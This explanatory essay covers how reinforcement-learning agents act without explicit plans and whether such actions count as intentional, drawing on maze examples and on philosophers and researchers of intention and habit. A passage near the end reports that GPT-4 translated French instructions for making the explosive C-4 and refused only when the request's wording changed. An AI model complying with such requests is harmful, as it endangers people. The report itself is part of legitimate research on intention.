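# Explaining fast, reflexive actions of learned agents that have no explicit plan

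## How an agent can act well without an explicit plan

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Such agents play video games, steer robots and choose web advertisements. Many of them pick each action in one quick computation, without listing future moves or writing out any reasoning first, yet the actions are often good. Researchers have three main candidate explanations. Past reward may have shaped a rule that the agent now applies. The agent may have a habit of repeating whatever it has often done. Or its network may be planning internally, in a form that nobody can read from the outside.

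An agent's policy is the rule that takes what the agent observes and returns an action, or a probability for each action. An action is reflexive when the agent chooses it by running the policy once, with no written reasoning and no search by an outside program. An explicit plan is a sequence of future actions stored in a form that the designers built in or that the agent writes out. Some agents, unlike reflexive ones, search before they act. Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, mention Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many possible continuations in a model of the task before the agent commits to a move.

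### States, rewards and values

A state is a description of the agent's situation, such as its position in a maze. An action moves the agent from one state to another, and a reward is a number that the agent receives. The standard formal version is the Markov decision process. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function *R*(*s*, *a*) and a transition function *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), which gives the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. A world model is any representation of these transitions that the agent has, whether built in or learned.

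The agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible over time. Since later rewards usually count for less, the total (the return) carries a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

*G* = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

A book-length overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives an example with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 that is 15 steps away is worth 0.86 now, and the same reward 17 steps away is worth 0.84, so the discount favours the shorter route. The value of a state, *V*(*s*), is the return an agent can expect from that state if it keeps following its policy. The value of an action, *Q*(*s*, *a*), is the expected return after taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy from then on. An empty corridor gives no reward itself, but its value is high if it leads to a large reward.

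Nobody hands the agent these values, so it has to estimate them. In temporal-difference learning, the most common method, the agent checks its estimate after every step. It adds the reward it has just received to the discounted value of the state it has reached, and subtracts the old estimate for the state it left:

δ = *R*(*s*, *a*) + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

It then adds a small fraction of δ to the old estimate. Over many visits, the value of a distant reward spreads back, state by state, to the state where the agent has to choose. The agent stores this estimate of future reward, called a cached value, and does not recompute it when it acts. The update rule keeps no record of which states the reward came through. Other algorithms adjust the policy directly, without using values to choose actions, and make an action more probable if good returns followed it.

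### One run of a trained network

In a small task the policy can be a table with one row per state. An agent that sees camera images would need far too many rows, so designers use a neural network, a function with a large number of adjustable parameters (written θ). The 2024 overview lays out what happens between an observation and an action. The observation arrives as a list of numbers, for instance the brightness of each pixel, and an encoder may compress it. An update function combines it with the agent's previous internal state and its last action to produce a new internal state, which serves as the agent's running summary of what it has seen. The policy turns this summary into the next action:

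*z*ₜ₊₁ = *SU*(*z*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ₊₁), then *a*ₜ₊₁ = π(*z*ₜ₊₁; θ)

In these formulas *o* is the observation, *z* the internal state, *a* the action and *SU* the update function. The simplest agents have no memory and feed the observation straight into the policy.

Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds them up, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the results on. The last layer produces a score for every available action. A final step converts the scores to probabilities, and the program takes the most likely action or draws one at random according to these probabilities. The learning algorithm changes the parameters θ more slowly than the network selects actions, and Ashton and Franklin note that the policy typically stays fixed after training.

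Although all of this looks much like a reflex, a deep network performs many operations in sequence during a single run, and an agent with memory can carry partial results from one run to the next. The definition of a reflexive action excludes an external search program, but the layers themselves could still do something that amounts to search.

### Training, computation and description

How an agent was trained, what it computes when it acts, and how people should describe the action are separate questions. Writers often confuse them, usually when using the term "model-free". In the 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning*, the term describes training. Model-free methods learn a controller without learning a model, while model-based methods learn a model and derive a controller from it. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) also applies the distinction to how an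 agent chooses an action. Model-free algorithms rely on cached values and need little computation at that point, whereas model-based ones simulate the consequences of different actions, which takes a lot of computation for an animal that must decide quickly to survive.

With a table of values the two usages coincide, because the table contains nothing to simulate with. With other agents they can come apart.

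An agent can train with a world model and still act reflexively. *A Look at Value-Based Decision-Time vs. Background Planning Methods Across Different Settings* (2022) distinguishes decision-time planning from background planning. In decision-time planning, the agent waits until it has to act, then generates possible courses of action, evaluates their predicted results and chooses accordingly. In background planning, the agent uses its model in advance to improve cached values for many states, and only looks up those values when it has to act. Russek and colleagues point out that, with enough simulated steps between real ones, the cached values can become about as good as those of an agent that works everything out from its model. In amortised planning, which is closely related, a search runs during training and the policy learns to reproduce its results without searching.

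The reverse case is an agent that trained without a built-in model but plans when it acts. Model-free training rewards a network's actions without restricting how its layers compute them, so it could in principle produce a network that compares possible futures internally, if doing so earned more reward. Experiments are needed to tell whether a particular agent does this. Ashton and Franklin describe a model-free agent as looking up an action without reflection. That is correct for an agent that uses a table, but for a deep network it assumes that the training method reveals the computation, which needs checking. They do acknowledge that the barrier between model-free and model-based methods is blurring.

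Even if an engineer could follow every multiplication in the network, people could still disagree about whether the agent went through a door in order to get what was behind it, because they disagree about what "in order to" requires.

### A maze with two doors

An agent at the start of a small maze faces two doors. The left door opens onto a short passage to a room worth 10, and the right door onto a short passage to a room worth 4. The maze contains no other rewards, the agent cannot turn back, and rewards are not discounted. After long training, the agent goes left almost every time. At least three different mechanisms would produce this behavior.

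- A lookup table holds one relevant entry: at the start, go left. The number 10 appears nowhere in it.
- An agent with stored values has 10 attached to the left door and 4 to the right door, and takes the larger. It has no information about passages or rooms.
- An agent that runs a short search has a world model. It follows the left door to the left passage and on to the room worth 10, does the same on the right, compares the totals and goes left.

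As long as the maze stays the same, the agents will all keep going left, so an observer can't tell them apart by watching them make that correct choice, even a thousand times. Measuring their speed doesn't help much either, since searching two routes takes almost no time.

The lookup table and the stored values are both consistent with a reward-shaped policy, in which the agent goes left because left earned more reward during training. A value-free habit can look identical from outside, but it is a tendency to repeat an action in a situation because the agent has often done it there, regardless of reward. Ordinary training makes the two hard to distinguish, because a learner repeats actions that are rewarded. An experimenter could separate them by locking the left door on nine training days out of ten. The agent would then have gone right far more often, even though left earned more reward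 whenever it was open. With both doors open again, an agent acting purely from habit would go right, while one with a reward-shaped policy would go left. The remaining explanation is hidden planning, in which the short search happens inside the network's own layers. An agent planning this way would also go left, so distinguishing hidden planning from a reward-shaped policy requires a different kind of change.

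### Changing the maze

In outcome devaluation, the experimenter makes an outcome worthless after training and checks whether the agent still acts to get it. In the maze, the experimenter empties the room worth 10, then starts the agent inside it a few times so that the agent learns of the change without going through the door or the passage. The experimenter then returns the agent to the start and records its first choice.

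Transition revaluation changes what an intermediate state leads to and tests whether earlier choices change at once. The rooms are worth the same as before, but the experimenter swaps where the passages lead, so the left one now leads to the room worth 4 and the right one to the room worth 10. The agent starts a few times in each passage and walks to the end. The test is again its first choice when it returns to the start.

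After either change, the right door is the best choice, but the agent has not yet gone through a door and experienced the new result. This matters because an agent that had walked from the left door to an empty room would lower its stored value for that door by ordinary learning, so a switch to the right door would not be evidence of planning. Experiments on people follow the same logic. In *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, participants first saw two sequences of three stimuli, each ending in a reward. They then saw shortened sequences that began at the second stimulus, with either the two rewards or the two third stimuli swapped. Finally, they said which of the two first stimuli they preferred, without having seen either since the original sequences.

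| Explanation | First choice after devaluation | First choice after transition revaluation | What changes the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-shaped policy | Left | Left | Going through the left door again and earning less |
| Value-free habit | Left | Left | Doing something else often enough |
| Hidden planning | Right | Right | Learning about the room or the passages |

For the standard algorithms, these predictions are all-or-nothing. Russek and colleagues stress that a model-free learner cannot make the right choice after such a change until it has new experience running from the test state to the place that changed, whatever its learning rate.

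Choosing the right-hand door after the room is emptied is weaker evidence of planning than it looks, because an agent can pass outcome devaluation without planning. It can store, for each state, how much time it expects to spend in every later state, and keep the rewards in a separate list. To value an option, it multiplies each expected time by that state's reward and adds the results, which takes about as little computation as reading a cached value. This agent passes outcome devaluation because emptying the room immediately lowers the value of every option that leads there. It fails transition revaluation because its stored forecast for the left door still ends in the old room.

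Unlike a rat, a network with fixed parameters cannot learn from a visit to the empty room by updating its weights. It can respond to the change only if its internal state carries a trace of the visit or if the change is visible in the observation, say in a picture of the whole maze. But a network trained on thousands of pictured mazes might go right at once because it has learned which pictures go with "right". That would be amortised planning, and the first choice alone would not distinguish it from a search inside the layers. Going left would not rule out planning, since a planner with a poor world model would do the same. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers have to use mazes that differ in kind from the training ones or examine the network's internal activity.

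### Why the explanation matters

Knowing whether an agent plans helps predict how it will behave when its environment changes. Model-free methods usually produce a good policy, but according to *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* they struggle to generalise to new tasks and have to relearn the policy when the environment's dynamics change. If a reward-shaped policy explains the left turn, the agent's owner should expect it to keep turning left, even into an empty or dangerous room, until further training corrects it. An agent that plans would probably adapt sooner. It might also reach the same goal by a route it never took in training, possibly one its designers would not want.

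The lack of a plan also raises the question of whether an agent's action can be called intended. Ashton and Franklin argue that intention does not require planning, and that a model-free agent can intend an outcome as long as we consider its policy together with the environment in which it learned. This matters because some laws depend on intent. They give the example of competition law, which often prohibits conduct intended to drive other companies out of business. If intention required planning, such a rule could not apply to an agent that only reacts.

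## Conceptual arguments: can an action be intentional without a plan?

Whether a model-free agent can intend an outcome depends on which of several philosophical senses of "intend" we use. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) distinguishes the intention with which someone acts from intentional action and from intentions for the future. A woman who waters her plants so that they will grow acts with the intention of making them grow. She also waters them intentionally, whereas if she knocked over the can, she would water them by accident. If she decides on Monday to water them on Friday, she has an intention for the future, which she keeps all week, even while asleep. An intention for the future looks a lot like a plan, but it is much less obvious that the other two require one.

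### The analogy with fast thinking

Ashton and Franklin draw on a theory of human thought associated with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, which describes two systems. System 1 is fast, effortless and intuitive, and reacts without analysing all the available information. System 2 is slow and analytical, and can correct System 1's responses. They compare a model-free agent, which chooses actions directly from its policy, to System 1, and an agent that searches through a world model to System 2. People do many things intentionally without stopping to think, so if the comparison holds, the absence of a reasoning step can't by itself show that an agent lacks intent.

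They support the comparison with Herbert Simon's argument, in *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992), that intuition is simply recognition. On his account, a cue in the situation gives an expert access to stored information, which supplies the answer. His example is a chess master who plays many weaker opponents at once. The master hardly looks ahead and picks moves almost entirely by recognition, yet plays only a little worse than in a tournament, so it would be strange to call those moves unintentional.

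But the chess master may have something that a trained policy lacks, a representation of what the action is for. Simon models expertise as a collection of if-then rules, and the "if" part of a rule can include a goal, so that the rule applies only when the expert has that goal. The lookup table in the two-door maze also acts by recognition, but its rule, "at the start, go left", doesn't include a goal.

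Ashton and Franklin themselves warn against relying on the psychology. Researchers who accept the two systems disagree about their features and how they interact. Some think that System 2 starts only when there is a problem, but noticing a problem takes some analysis, so an analytical process would already have to be running. Others think that both systems run in parallel, which seems wasteful whenever they reach the same answer. In a hybrid theory, a shallow monitoring process always runs, and a deeper one starts when the monitor finds a conflict. People's longer response times on some tasks may reflect more processing of the same type, which would not require a second system. Ashton and Franklin conclude that resembling System 1 or System 2 doesn't make an algorithm more scientifically valid. The two-system theory doesn't include the concept of intention, so experiments on the two systems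 can't settle whether fast actions are intentional. The pairing of System 1 with model-free learning is also uncertain, since some automatic human responses appear to depend on a model.

A possible objection is that a model-free agent is like a sleepwalker and so has no intent. In criminal law, a defendant who did something while asleep can plead automatism, meaning that he was unaware of his behaviour, and courts have acquitted people on this ground. Ashton and Franklin reply that automatism seems to fall outside the two-systems theory altogether. They think a better match for System 1 is provocation, where someone reasonably and briefly loses control, which reduces a person's guilt without removing it. Their reply shows that the law can treat fast action as intentional, but it does not establish whether a trained network is more like a provoked person or a sleepwalker.

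### Duff's definition and the problem of belief

For a definition of intent, Ashton and Franklin turn to the legal philosopher R. A. Duff. On his account, someone acts with the intention of bringing about X if three things are true:

- the agent wants X;
- the agent believes that the action might bring about X;
- the agent acts because of that belief.

The definition does not mention planning, and the belief can be modest, since the action only has to be one that *might* work.

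Ashton and Franklin argue that an agent can be said to desire an outcome if its designers reward it more for that outcome than for others. In the maze, that outcome is reaching the room worth 10. But the reward function belongs to the training process, and after training, an agent with fixed parameters can keep acting without receiving another reward. If it has a desire, the desire must therefore be something in the agent that training produced. The stored value of 10 might qualify, but the lookup table contains nothing comparable.

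Belief is harder to establish. During training, going left led to the better room, so the learning algorithm made going left more probable. Ashton and Franklin suggest that this could satisfy both remaining conditions, because experience shaped the policy to favour the action that brings about X, and the agent now acts according to that policy. But they wonder whether they are "stretching belief too far", because an agent without a model does not know whether X is possible from where it is.

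This doubt is reasonable. A belief that the left door leads to the room worth 10 is about a door, a room and a connection between them, and it would be false if someone had bricked up the passage. A person who has this belief can also combine it with other information, such as learning that the room is empty, and work out that going left is pointless. The agent with stored values can be wrong about how much reward follows the left door, but it has no information about where the door leads. The lookup table contains nothing that could be true or false. Only the agent that runs a short search clearly satisfies Duff's second condition, because its world model links the door to the passage and the passage to the room.

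Ashton and Franklin's suggestion also uses one fact about a trained policy, its history of reward, to satisfy two of Duff's conditions. The history has to count both as the agent's belief that its action will bring about what it wants and as the agent's acting because of that belief. Duff makes the second of these a separate condition, his third, because people can believe that an action will bring about something they want and still do it for another reason. A man may know that taking a job will annoy his rival, and may want to annoy him, but take the job purely for the money. If the history of reward satisfies both conditions, the agent could never have the belief and act for a different reason, which is the case the third condition is meant to exclude.

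Someone could reply that a belief is just a reliable pattern of behaviour. On this view, an agent that reached the better room from any starting point in a large maze, including ones it had never seen, would be a more convincing believer than an agent that had learned only one turn. This is reasonable, but it makes belief a matter of degree and requires tests outside the training situations, so the training history alone is not enough to establish that an agent has a belief.

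Other definitions avoid the word "belief", but some of them still impose the same requirement. Ashton and Franklin cite the psychologists Quillien and German, for whom an agent intended X if its attitude towards X caused X. They also cite an earlier proposal by Ashton, which requires that X was the agent's goal, that the agent had a choice, and that the action foreseeably caused X. In Ward and colleagues' summary of the conditions for this earlier proposal, the first is that the agent itself foresees the result. A pure model-free agent seems unable to meet that condition, since Ashton and Franklin accept that such an agent cannot predict what its action will change.

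### Failure and disappointment

Duff's second test may suit a model-free agent better. Under this test, an agent intends an effect if, when acting, it would consider the action a failure without that effect. Ashton and Franklin propose applying the test to agents with a value function by asking what would disappoint them.

They do not work out the details, but the temporal-difference error δ is an obvious candidate for disappointment. Suppose someone secretly empties the room on the left. The agent with stored values goes left, expects 10 and receives nothing, so δ = 0 − 10 = −10. The agent already expected 10 when it chose the door, which partly meets the requirement that the outcome be a failure from the agent's own point of view at that time.

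However, a value function measures only how much reward is missing, not what is missing. Suppose the reward of 10 came from a piece of cheese, and someone replaces it with chocolate that is also worth 10. The agent gets no cheese, but δ is zero, so by this test the cheese was never part of its intention. At most, the agent intended to receive a reward of 10. Using this test, a court that wants to know whether a pricing program intended to drive a competitor out of business would learn only that the program expected a certain profit.

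A value function also includes side effects. If a bell in the left passage added 1 to the reward, its silence would produce a small disappointment, even though the agent would have gone left without it. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that someone has to separate goals and necessary means from side effects. They argue, for example, that a recommender system built to maximise user engagement might intend to change its users' preferences if it could not reach the same engagement otherwise. Finding out whether it could takes a causal analysis that the agent cannot carry out, but they think it would be unsatisfactory to conclude that the intent is therefore absent.

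The test also has a problem with algorithms that use a value function only to train the policy. The value function may indicate that an outcome was worse than expected, but the policy does not use it when choosing an action, so the expectation did not make the agent go left.

### The role of the training environment

Ashton and Franklin attribute intent to a model-free agent only when it is considered together with its training environment. They reason that intent is a state of the actor, so a judge should assess it using whatever the actor used to form its strategy. For a model-free agent, this is the training data or the simulator that produced the data.

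Ashton and Franklin draw on Simon's discussion of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. Simon describes people who solve it mostly in their heads, and others who work out each move by looking at the disks. He then imagines a woman explaining the solution to two friends without a puzzle at hand. Each of them has to form a mental representation of the puzzle so that she can describe the moves and her friends can follow. Simon adds that things might be quite different with a real puzzle present. Ashton and Franklin compare a trained policy to a strategy learned by working directly on the disks, and argue that the policy becomes extremely difficult to explain once it is separated from the environment in which the agent learned it.

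Simon's example is about explaining a solution, whereas Ashton and Franklin's conclusion is about having an intention. A man who can solve the puzzle only by looking at the disks may be unable to explain his method without them, but he still intended to solve the puzzle. The example therefore supports their conclusion less well than their practical advice, which is that a model-free agent cannot explain its own actions, and that software which assigns intentions to agents needs a world model and, to be accurate, access to the training environment. They add that juries can judge human defendants partly because people share an understanding of the world, and that a jury cannot assume an algorithm shares it.

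Suppose a programmer types the rule "at the start, go left" into a table, and a learning algorithm produces an identical table after a million trials. The two agents will behave identically in every maze, but the conclusion implies that only the trained one could have an intention. This implication is less strange given that some philosophers also hold that a person's habitual action is intentional only if the habit has the right history.

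### Bratman on intentions as plans

The philosopher Michael Bratman gives planning a much larger role. His *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) treats intentions as parts of partial plans, which serve as inputs to further reasoning. In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), he says these plans settle questions about the future, raise the problem of how to carry them out, rule out some solutions and guide action.

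A man who decides in March to visit his sister in June has settled whether to go. He now has to find a way of getting there, and he can't accept an invitation elsewhere for the same week. His plan is partial because he has not yet chosen a train. Bratman's rational standards for such plans are consistency, coherence between means and ends, and stability over time. He would be making a mistake if he firmly intended to visit but refused to take any step towards getting there. Merely wanting to visit would not commit him in this way.

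The lookup table in the maze has no intentions of this type. Nothing in it concerns what the agent will do after the first door, and the agent's next action depends only on its next observation. An agent with memory might have such intentions, because its internal state could carry a commitment from one step to the next. To count as a commitment in Bratman's sense, that state would have to keep the agent on its chosen route when a slightly better alternative appeared, and lead it to look for another route when the first was blocked.

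In Bratman's theory, plans serve partly to make later deliberation unnecessary, so a person can act quickly, without fresh deliberation, and still be carrying out a decision made long before. The maze agent's quick action does not carry out an earlier decision, unless training counts as one.

Bratman also uses the word "policy", but he means a standing intention to do something whenever a certain situation arises. *Habitual agency* (Owens, 2017) gives the example of a man who decides to run every lunchtime. He adopts the policy for a reason, such as his health, and it then keeps him from reconsidering every day whether to run. A summer shower should not make him reconsider, but a tropical storm should. If he learns that running is more likely to give him a seizure than to lengthen his life, the policy no longer makes sense of his running. Owens compares a policy that someone still follows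 after learning something like this to a hypnotic suggestion.

A policy in reinforcement learning determines how the agent acts in every situation it can meet, but the agent never adopted the policy for a reason and cannot reconsider it while its parameters are fixed. An agent that keeps going left after visiting the emptied room resembles the man who keeps running after the bad news, except that nothing in the agent connects the news to its policy.

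### Planning as simulation

*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, an abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP), uses reinforcement learning to criticise Bratman. It defines planning as using a model of the environment to simulate the outcomes of future decisions. The evidence comes from tasks in which a first choice affects how likely different options are to appear at a second stage. People's first choices depend on how likely each second stage is and on what its options are worth, as one would expect if they were simulating both stages.

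The abstract rejects two parts of Bratman's theory. The first is that forming an intention ends deliberation and comes before planning. If planning is simulation, then planning is the deliberation, and an intention can at best form at the same time. The second is that an intention moves a person from thinking about ends to thinking about means. A simulation runs through sequences of actions and their outcomes, so it selects means and ends together. This includes small movements, since someone deciding to get a drink can treat a bundle of arm movements as a single option in the simulation.

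Under this definition, an agent plans only if it simulates, so neither the reward-shaped policy nor the value-free habit counts as planning. An agent whose network simulates internally does plan, even if nobody can read the simulation from outside. In amortised planning, the planning is finished before the agent acts.

The implications for intention are less clear, because the abstract defines only planning and its remark about timing concerns agents that do plan. If intentions can form only as part of a simulation, model-free agents have none, and Ashton and Franklin are wrong. But someone could accept the definition of planning and still hold that an agent that doesn't simulate acts with an intention.

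The criticism may also miss part of what interests Bratman, which is how people with limited time make decisions that last. A game-playing program might search before each move and discard the search after playing it. By the abstract's definition, this program plans constantly, but it is never committed to anything beyond its next move. The man who decided in March to visit his sister, by contrast, is committed to going but has not simulated the journey. Bundling small movements into one option helps with the drink, because he already knows how to move his arm, but it does not obviously help with the trip, because he has not yet thought about how to get there.

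The abstract's evidence also carries over poorly to trained networks, which may respond correctly to changed transitions through amortised planning alone.

### Habit and the right history

The philosopher Donald Davidson held that an action can be intentional without deliberation. If intentions always required deliberation, most of what people do in a day would be unintentional. Davidson's example is a cook who adds spice to a stew to improve the taste, without any reasoning. For Davidson, it is enough that the cook has attitudes and beliefs from which she *could* have reasoned that adding spice was desirable, had she been aware of them and had the time.

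Schlosser (2019), in *Dual-system theory and the role of consciousness in intentional action*, thinks this is not quite enough. He argues that adding the spice seems intentional, even when the cook's mind is elsewhere, partly because she could tell us her intention if we asked, and partly because we assume she has done this many times before, sometimes with a conscious intention. He therefore allows two ways for an action to be intentional. Either a conscious intention starts and guides it, or it comes from a habit that the person formed by acting with a conscious intention or consciously endorsed later. If the action comes from a habit, the intention must also be one that the person can access and would still endorse. By this standard, someone who turns right at the first junction on the way to work, without noticing the junction, turns intentionally.

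Schlosser contrasts this with a person who has absorbed a social stereotype. Seeing a member of the stereotyped group triggers a goal of being rude, which the person pursues without being aware of it. Schlosser calls the rudeness goal-directed because it can be flexible and suited to the situation, but he denies that it is intentional because the person never consciously formed or endorsed the goal. The case relies partly on experiments in which words or images unconsciously trigger behaviour. Schlosser notes that several attempts to replicate such experiments failed or found much smaller effects, but his distinction between goal-directed and intentional action does not depend on how often such cases occur.

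Ashton and Franklin cite Schlosser to support the idea of intention in System 1. They quote his statement that it is sufficient for an accessible intention to guide the action, but he is describing the standard view there, and he goes on to argue that accessibility is not sufficient. His own account fits poorly with their conclusion. A trained maze agent has presumably never had a conscious intention, so its history can't make its present action intentional. If its network represents the better room as a goal, its action is at most goal-directed, like that of the person with the absorbed stereotype. The lookup table's action is not even goal-directed.

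A defender of Ashton and Franklin could drop the requirement of consciousness and still hold that history matters, with training taking the place of conscious practice. But absorbed stereotypes would then probably count as intentional too, since a person's surroundings shaped them in much the same way.

Owens argues that habit by itself can make an action intelligible, whereas many philosophers hold that an action makes sense as intentional only if the agent sees something good in it. In his example, Chris arrives at a beach where nearly everyone is naked, thinks "I don't go naked in public" and keeps his swimming trunks on. Chris does not weigh the advantages, and he may see none, but he clearly keeps the trunks on intentionally. Owens compares him with a man who walks on Monday for the sunshine, on Tuesday to get away from work and on Wednesday to escape a family row. By Friday the man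 has a habit of walking, and he may walk intentionally on a day when none of those reasons applies.

Owens sets conditions that a trained agent does not obviously meet, even though a value-free habit also continues regardless of what the action earns. The person must have acquired the habit by repeatedly choosing the action because it seemed to have some point. The habit must also remain under the control of the person's values, so that Chris would stop if he came to think the habit itself was worthless. Owens excludes probing a gap in one's teeth with one's tongue, because this can develop without anyone considering its merits. He excludes nail-biting for a similar reason, even if the person could stop on learning that it disgusts someone. A maze agent that goes right because the left door was usually locked seems closer to the tongue-probing case than to Chris, because it has no separate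 evaluation of whether going right is a good habit.

Critics can also question the examples. Chris might want to avoid embarrassment, which would be a reason. Owens replies that Chris might act the same way even if he were proud of his body. Critics can also argue that habits save the effort of deliberating, so Chris's action conforms to a good reason even though he isn't thinking of it. Owens answers that conformity can't be enough, because a man who compulsively eats sawdust would not be making sense even if the sawdust happened to cure a vitamin deficiency. Owens himself raises a harder question. If we can learn nothing about the value of a particular action from the value of a habit, it is not obvious how the habit's value can make sense of the action.

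### Securing the outcome in advance

Ward and colleagues define intention using a comparison that an experimenter can carry out. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent if that action were guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants so that they will grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would not bother, so their growth is her reason for watering them.

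The comparison separates aims from side effects. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would not have set the fire if he were guaranteed the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. But he would still have set it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car. Necessary steps also count as intended. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if the beans were already there.

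In the formal version, the agent follows policy π and could have followed another policy π̂. The experimenter, or the theorist, fixes a set of outcomes *Y* at the values they would have had under π. The agent intended those outcomes if

𝔼[*U* under π] ≤ 𝔼[*U* under π̂, with *Y* fixed as under π]

where *U* is the agent's total utility and 𝔼 is its expected value. *Y* must also be as small as possible, so that irrelevant outcomes do not slip in. The set can contain several outcomes because people often have more than one reason. Alice may give to charity to help people, to look good and to reduce her taxes, and any one of these alone might not have persuaded her.

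The two-door maze needs a coin worth 1 in the right passage. Going left still earns 10 and going right now earns 1 + 4 = 5, so the agent goes left. The experimenter then guarantees that the agent will reach a room worth 10 by making both passages lead to one. Going left earns 10 and going right earns 11. If getting to a room worth 10 was the agent's reason for going left, it should now go right. Without the coin, the two doors would be equally good, and an agent could keep going left out of indifference.

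Ward and colleagues give two versions of the definition. The subjective version uses the agent's beliefs about what causes what, so it has the same difficulty as Duff's second condition when an agent has no model. The behavioural version depends only on whether the agent changes its policy after the experimenter secures the outcome, so it requires no access to the agent's beliefs or goals.

The result of the behavioural test depends on what counts as the agent. If their tables are fixed, the lookup agent and the agent with stored values both keep going left, so neither intended to reach the room. The agent that searches goes right once its model includes the change. But Ward and colleagues represent an agent as something that assigns a policy to each version of the environment, and their definition doesn't specify how it arrives at that policy. If retraining is allowed, a reward-driven learner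 will also learn to go right. It therefore passes the test if its training process counts as part of the agent, even though the finished policy alone fails. This makes Ashton and Franklin's conclusion about the training environment precise.

Ward and colleagues apply the test to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game where the player runs through a level to collect a coin. In the standard version, the coin is always at the far right. Other researchers had placed the coin directly in front of an agent trained this way and found that it carried on to the end of the level. Ward and colleagues conclude that the agent had not intended to get the coin, though strictly they claim only that the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour, because they could not check every combination of outcomes. Agents trained with coins in many places did change course, so by this test they had intended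 to get the coin.

The first CoinRun agent also poses a problem for inferring an agent's desires from its reward function. Its designers rewarded it for collecting the coin, so on Ashton and Franklin's proposal it desired the coin, but its behaviour suggests that training gave it a tendency to run to the right.

The second agent passes the test, but this does not show that it plans. A network that has learned to head for a coin wherever one appears on the screen would pass without simulating anything. So an action can be intentional without a plan under the behavioural definition. This is partly because the definition is very broad. Ward and colleagues recognise that anything that adapts to changes may have intentions under it. A thermostat switches off the heating when the room is already warm, so it would count as intending to warm the room.

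To limit this, they say that the definition is more appropriate for systems that are better modelled as rational agents. They prove that the behavioural and subjective versions coincide if the agent responds optimally to every possible change in its environment and departs from its default behaviour only to gain utility. This is a very strong assumption. They also cite Richens and Everitt's result that the behaviour of such an agent contains enough information to recover the correct causal model of its environment. An agent that fully met the assumption would therefore be nothing like the lookup table, and we would have little reason to deny that it had beliefs about where the doors lead.

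Real agents are far from this ideal, and securing an outcome can change more than the experimenter wants. When Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, it complied. It refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Applied literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. But the added sentence also named the explosive, which may have caused the refusal. Moving a coin in a video game has the same weakness, since it also changes the picture the network receives. An experimenter can reduce the problem by securing the same outcome in several ways that look different to the agent and checking whether its behaviour changes each time.

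## Formal models of habit and stored value

Many actions that fail the tests for intention above look like habits. Researchers have built computational models of habit, which differ on whether habits depend on reward.

### Habit as a stored value

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that the brain has two systems for choosing actions and matched each to a class of reinforcement learning algorithm. A tree-search system plans at decision time, and a caching system relies on stored values. Daw and colleagues identified habits with the caching system, and many researchers now use "habitual" and "model-free" interchangeably.

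The standard rule for learning these numbers is Q-learning, which Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, call the canonical algorithm of its kind. The agent takes action *a* in state *s*, receives a reward *r* and arrives in state *s*′. It then calculates an error and corrects the stored value by a fraction of it:

δ = *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + ηδ

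The learning rate η lies between 0 and 1, and the "max" term is the stored value of the best action in the new state. This is the temporal-difference rule applied to the values of actions instead of states, so the agent can choose by comparing the values of the available actions.

Suppose every value in the two-door maze starts at zero, the learning rate is 0.1, and the agent collects the reward once it is inside the room. On the first trip through the left door, the value of collecting the reward rises from 0 to 1, while the values of the passage and the door stay at 0. On the second trip, the passage's value rises to 0.1. The door's value first changes on the third trip, when it rises to 0.01. After enough trips, all three values are close to 10.

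Daw and colleagues identify cached values with habits because a cached value doesn't record which outcome it came from. Psychologists call an action habitual if an animal keeps doing it after the outcome has lost its value, and an agent with cached values does the same. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* notes that both habits and cached values come from an individual's own past actions, whereas in classical conditioning an animal passively learns that one event predicts another.

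A brain with two systems needs a way to choose between them when they disagree. In the model, each system keeps a probability distribution over the value of every action, and the agent uses the mean of whichever distribution has the smaller variance. It then picks an action at random, with higher-valued actions more likely. The variance measures uncertainty about an action's value, not randomness in its outcome. If the system has learned that a lever delivers food exactly half the time, the lever's value is certain even though the result of each press is not.

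The two systems make different kinds of errors. Tree search uses each experience efficiently, because discovering where a passage leads immediately changes the estimated value of every route through it. But real trees are too big to search completely, so Daw and colleagues assume that every step of the search adds noise. Cached values change slowly, as the door's value did above, but reading one adds almost no noise. Daw and colleagues also assume that the task may change at any time, so old experience becomes less relevant and neither system's estimates are ever completely certain.

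Daw and colleagues simulated a rat that presses a lever and then goes to a food tray. Early in training, tree search gave more certain value estimates than the cache. After long training, the cache's estimate was more certain for the lever press, but tree search's was still more certain for going to the tray, which is one step closer to the food. When the simulated rat could either press a lever or pull a chain, for two different foods, tree search also continued to control the press or pull, because the same amount of experience was spread over more states and actions. Published experiments on rats had found a similar pattern.

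Both systems in this model select actions to maximize reward, and the cache is sometimes more accurate, so a habit is not a lapse of reason. A program can also combine the two by searching part of the way along a route and then using a cached value for the rest, and Daw and colleagues think a brain might do the same.

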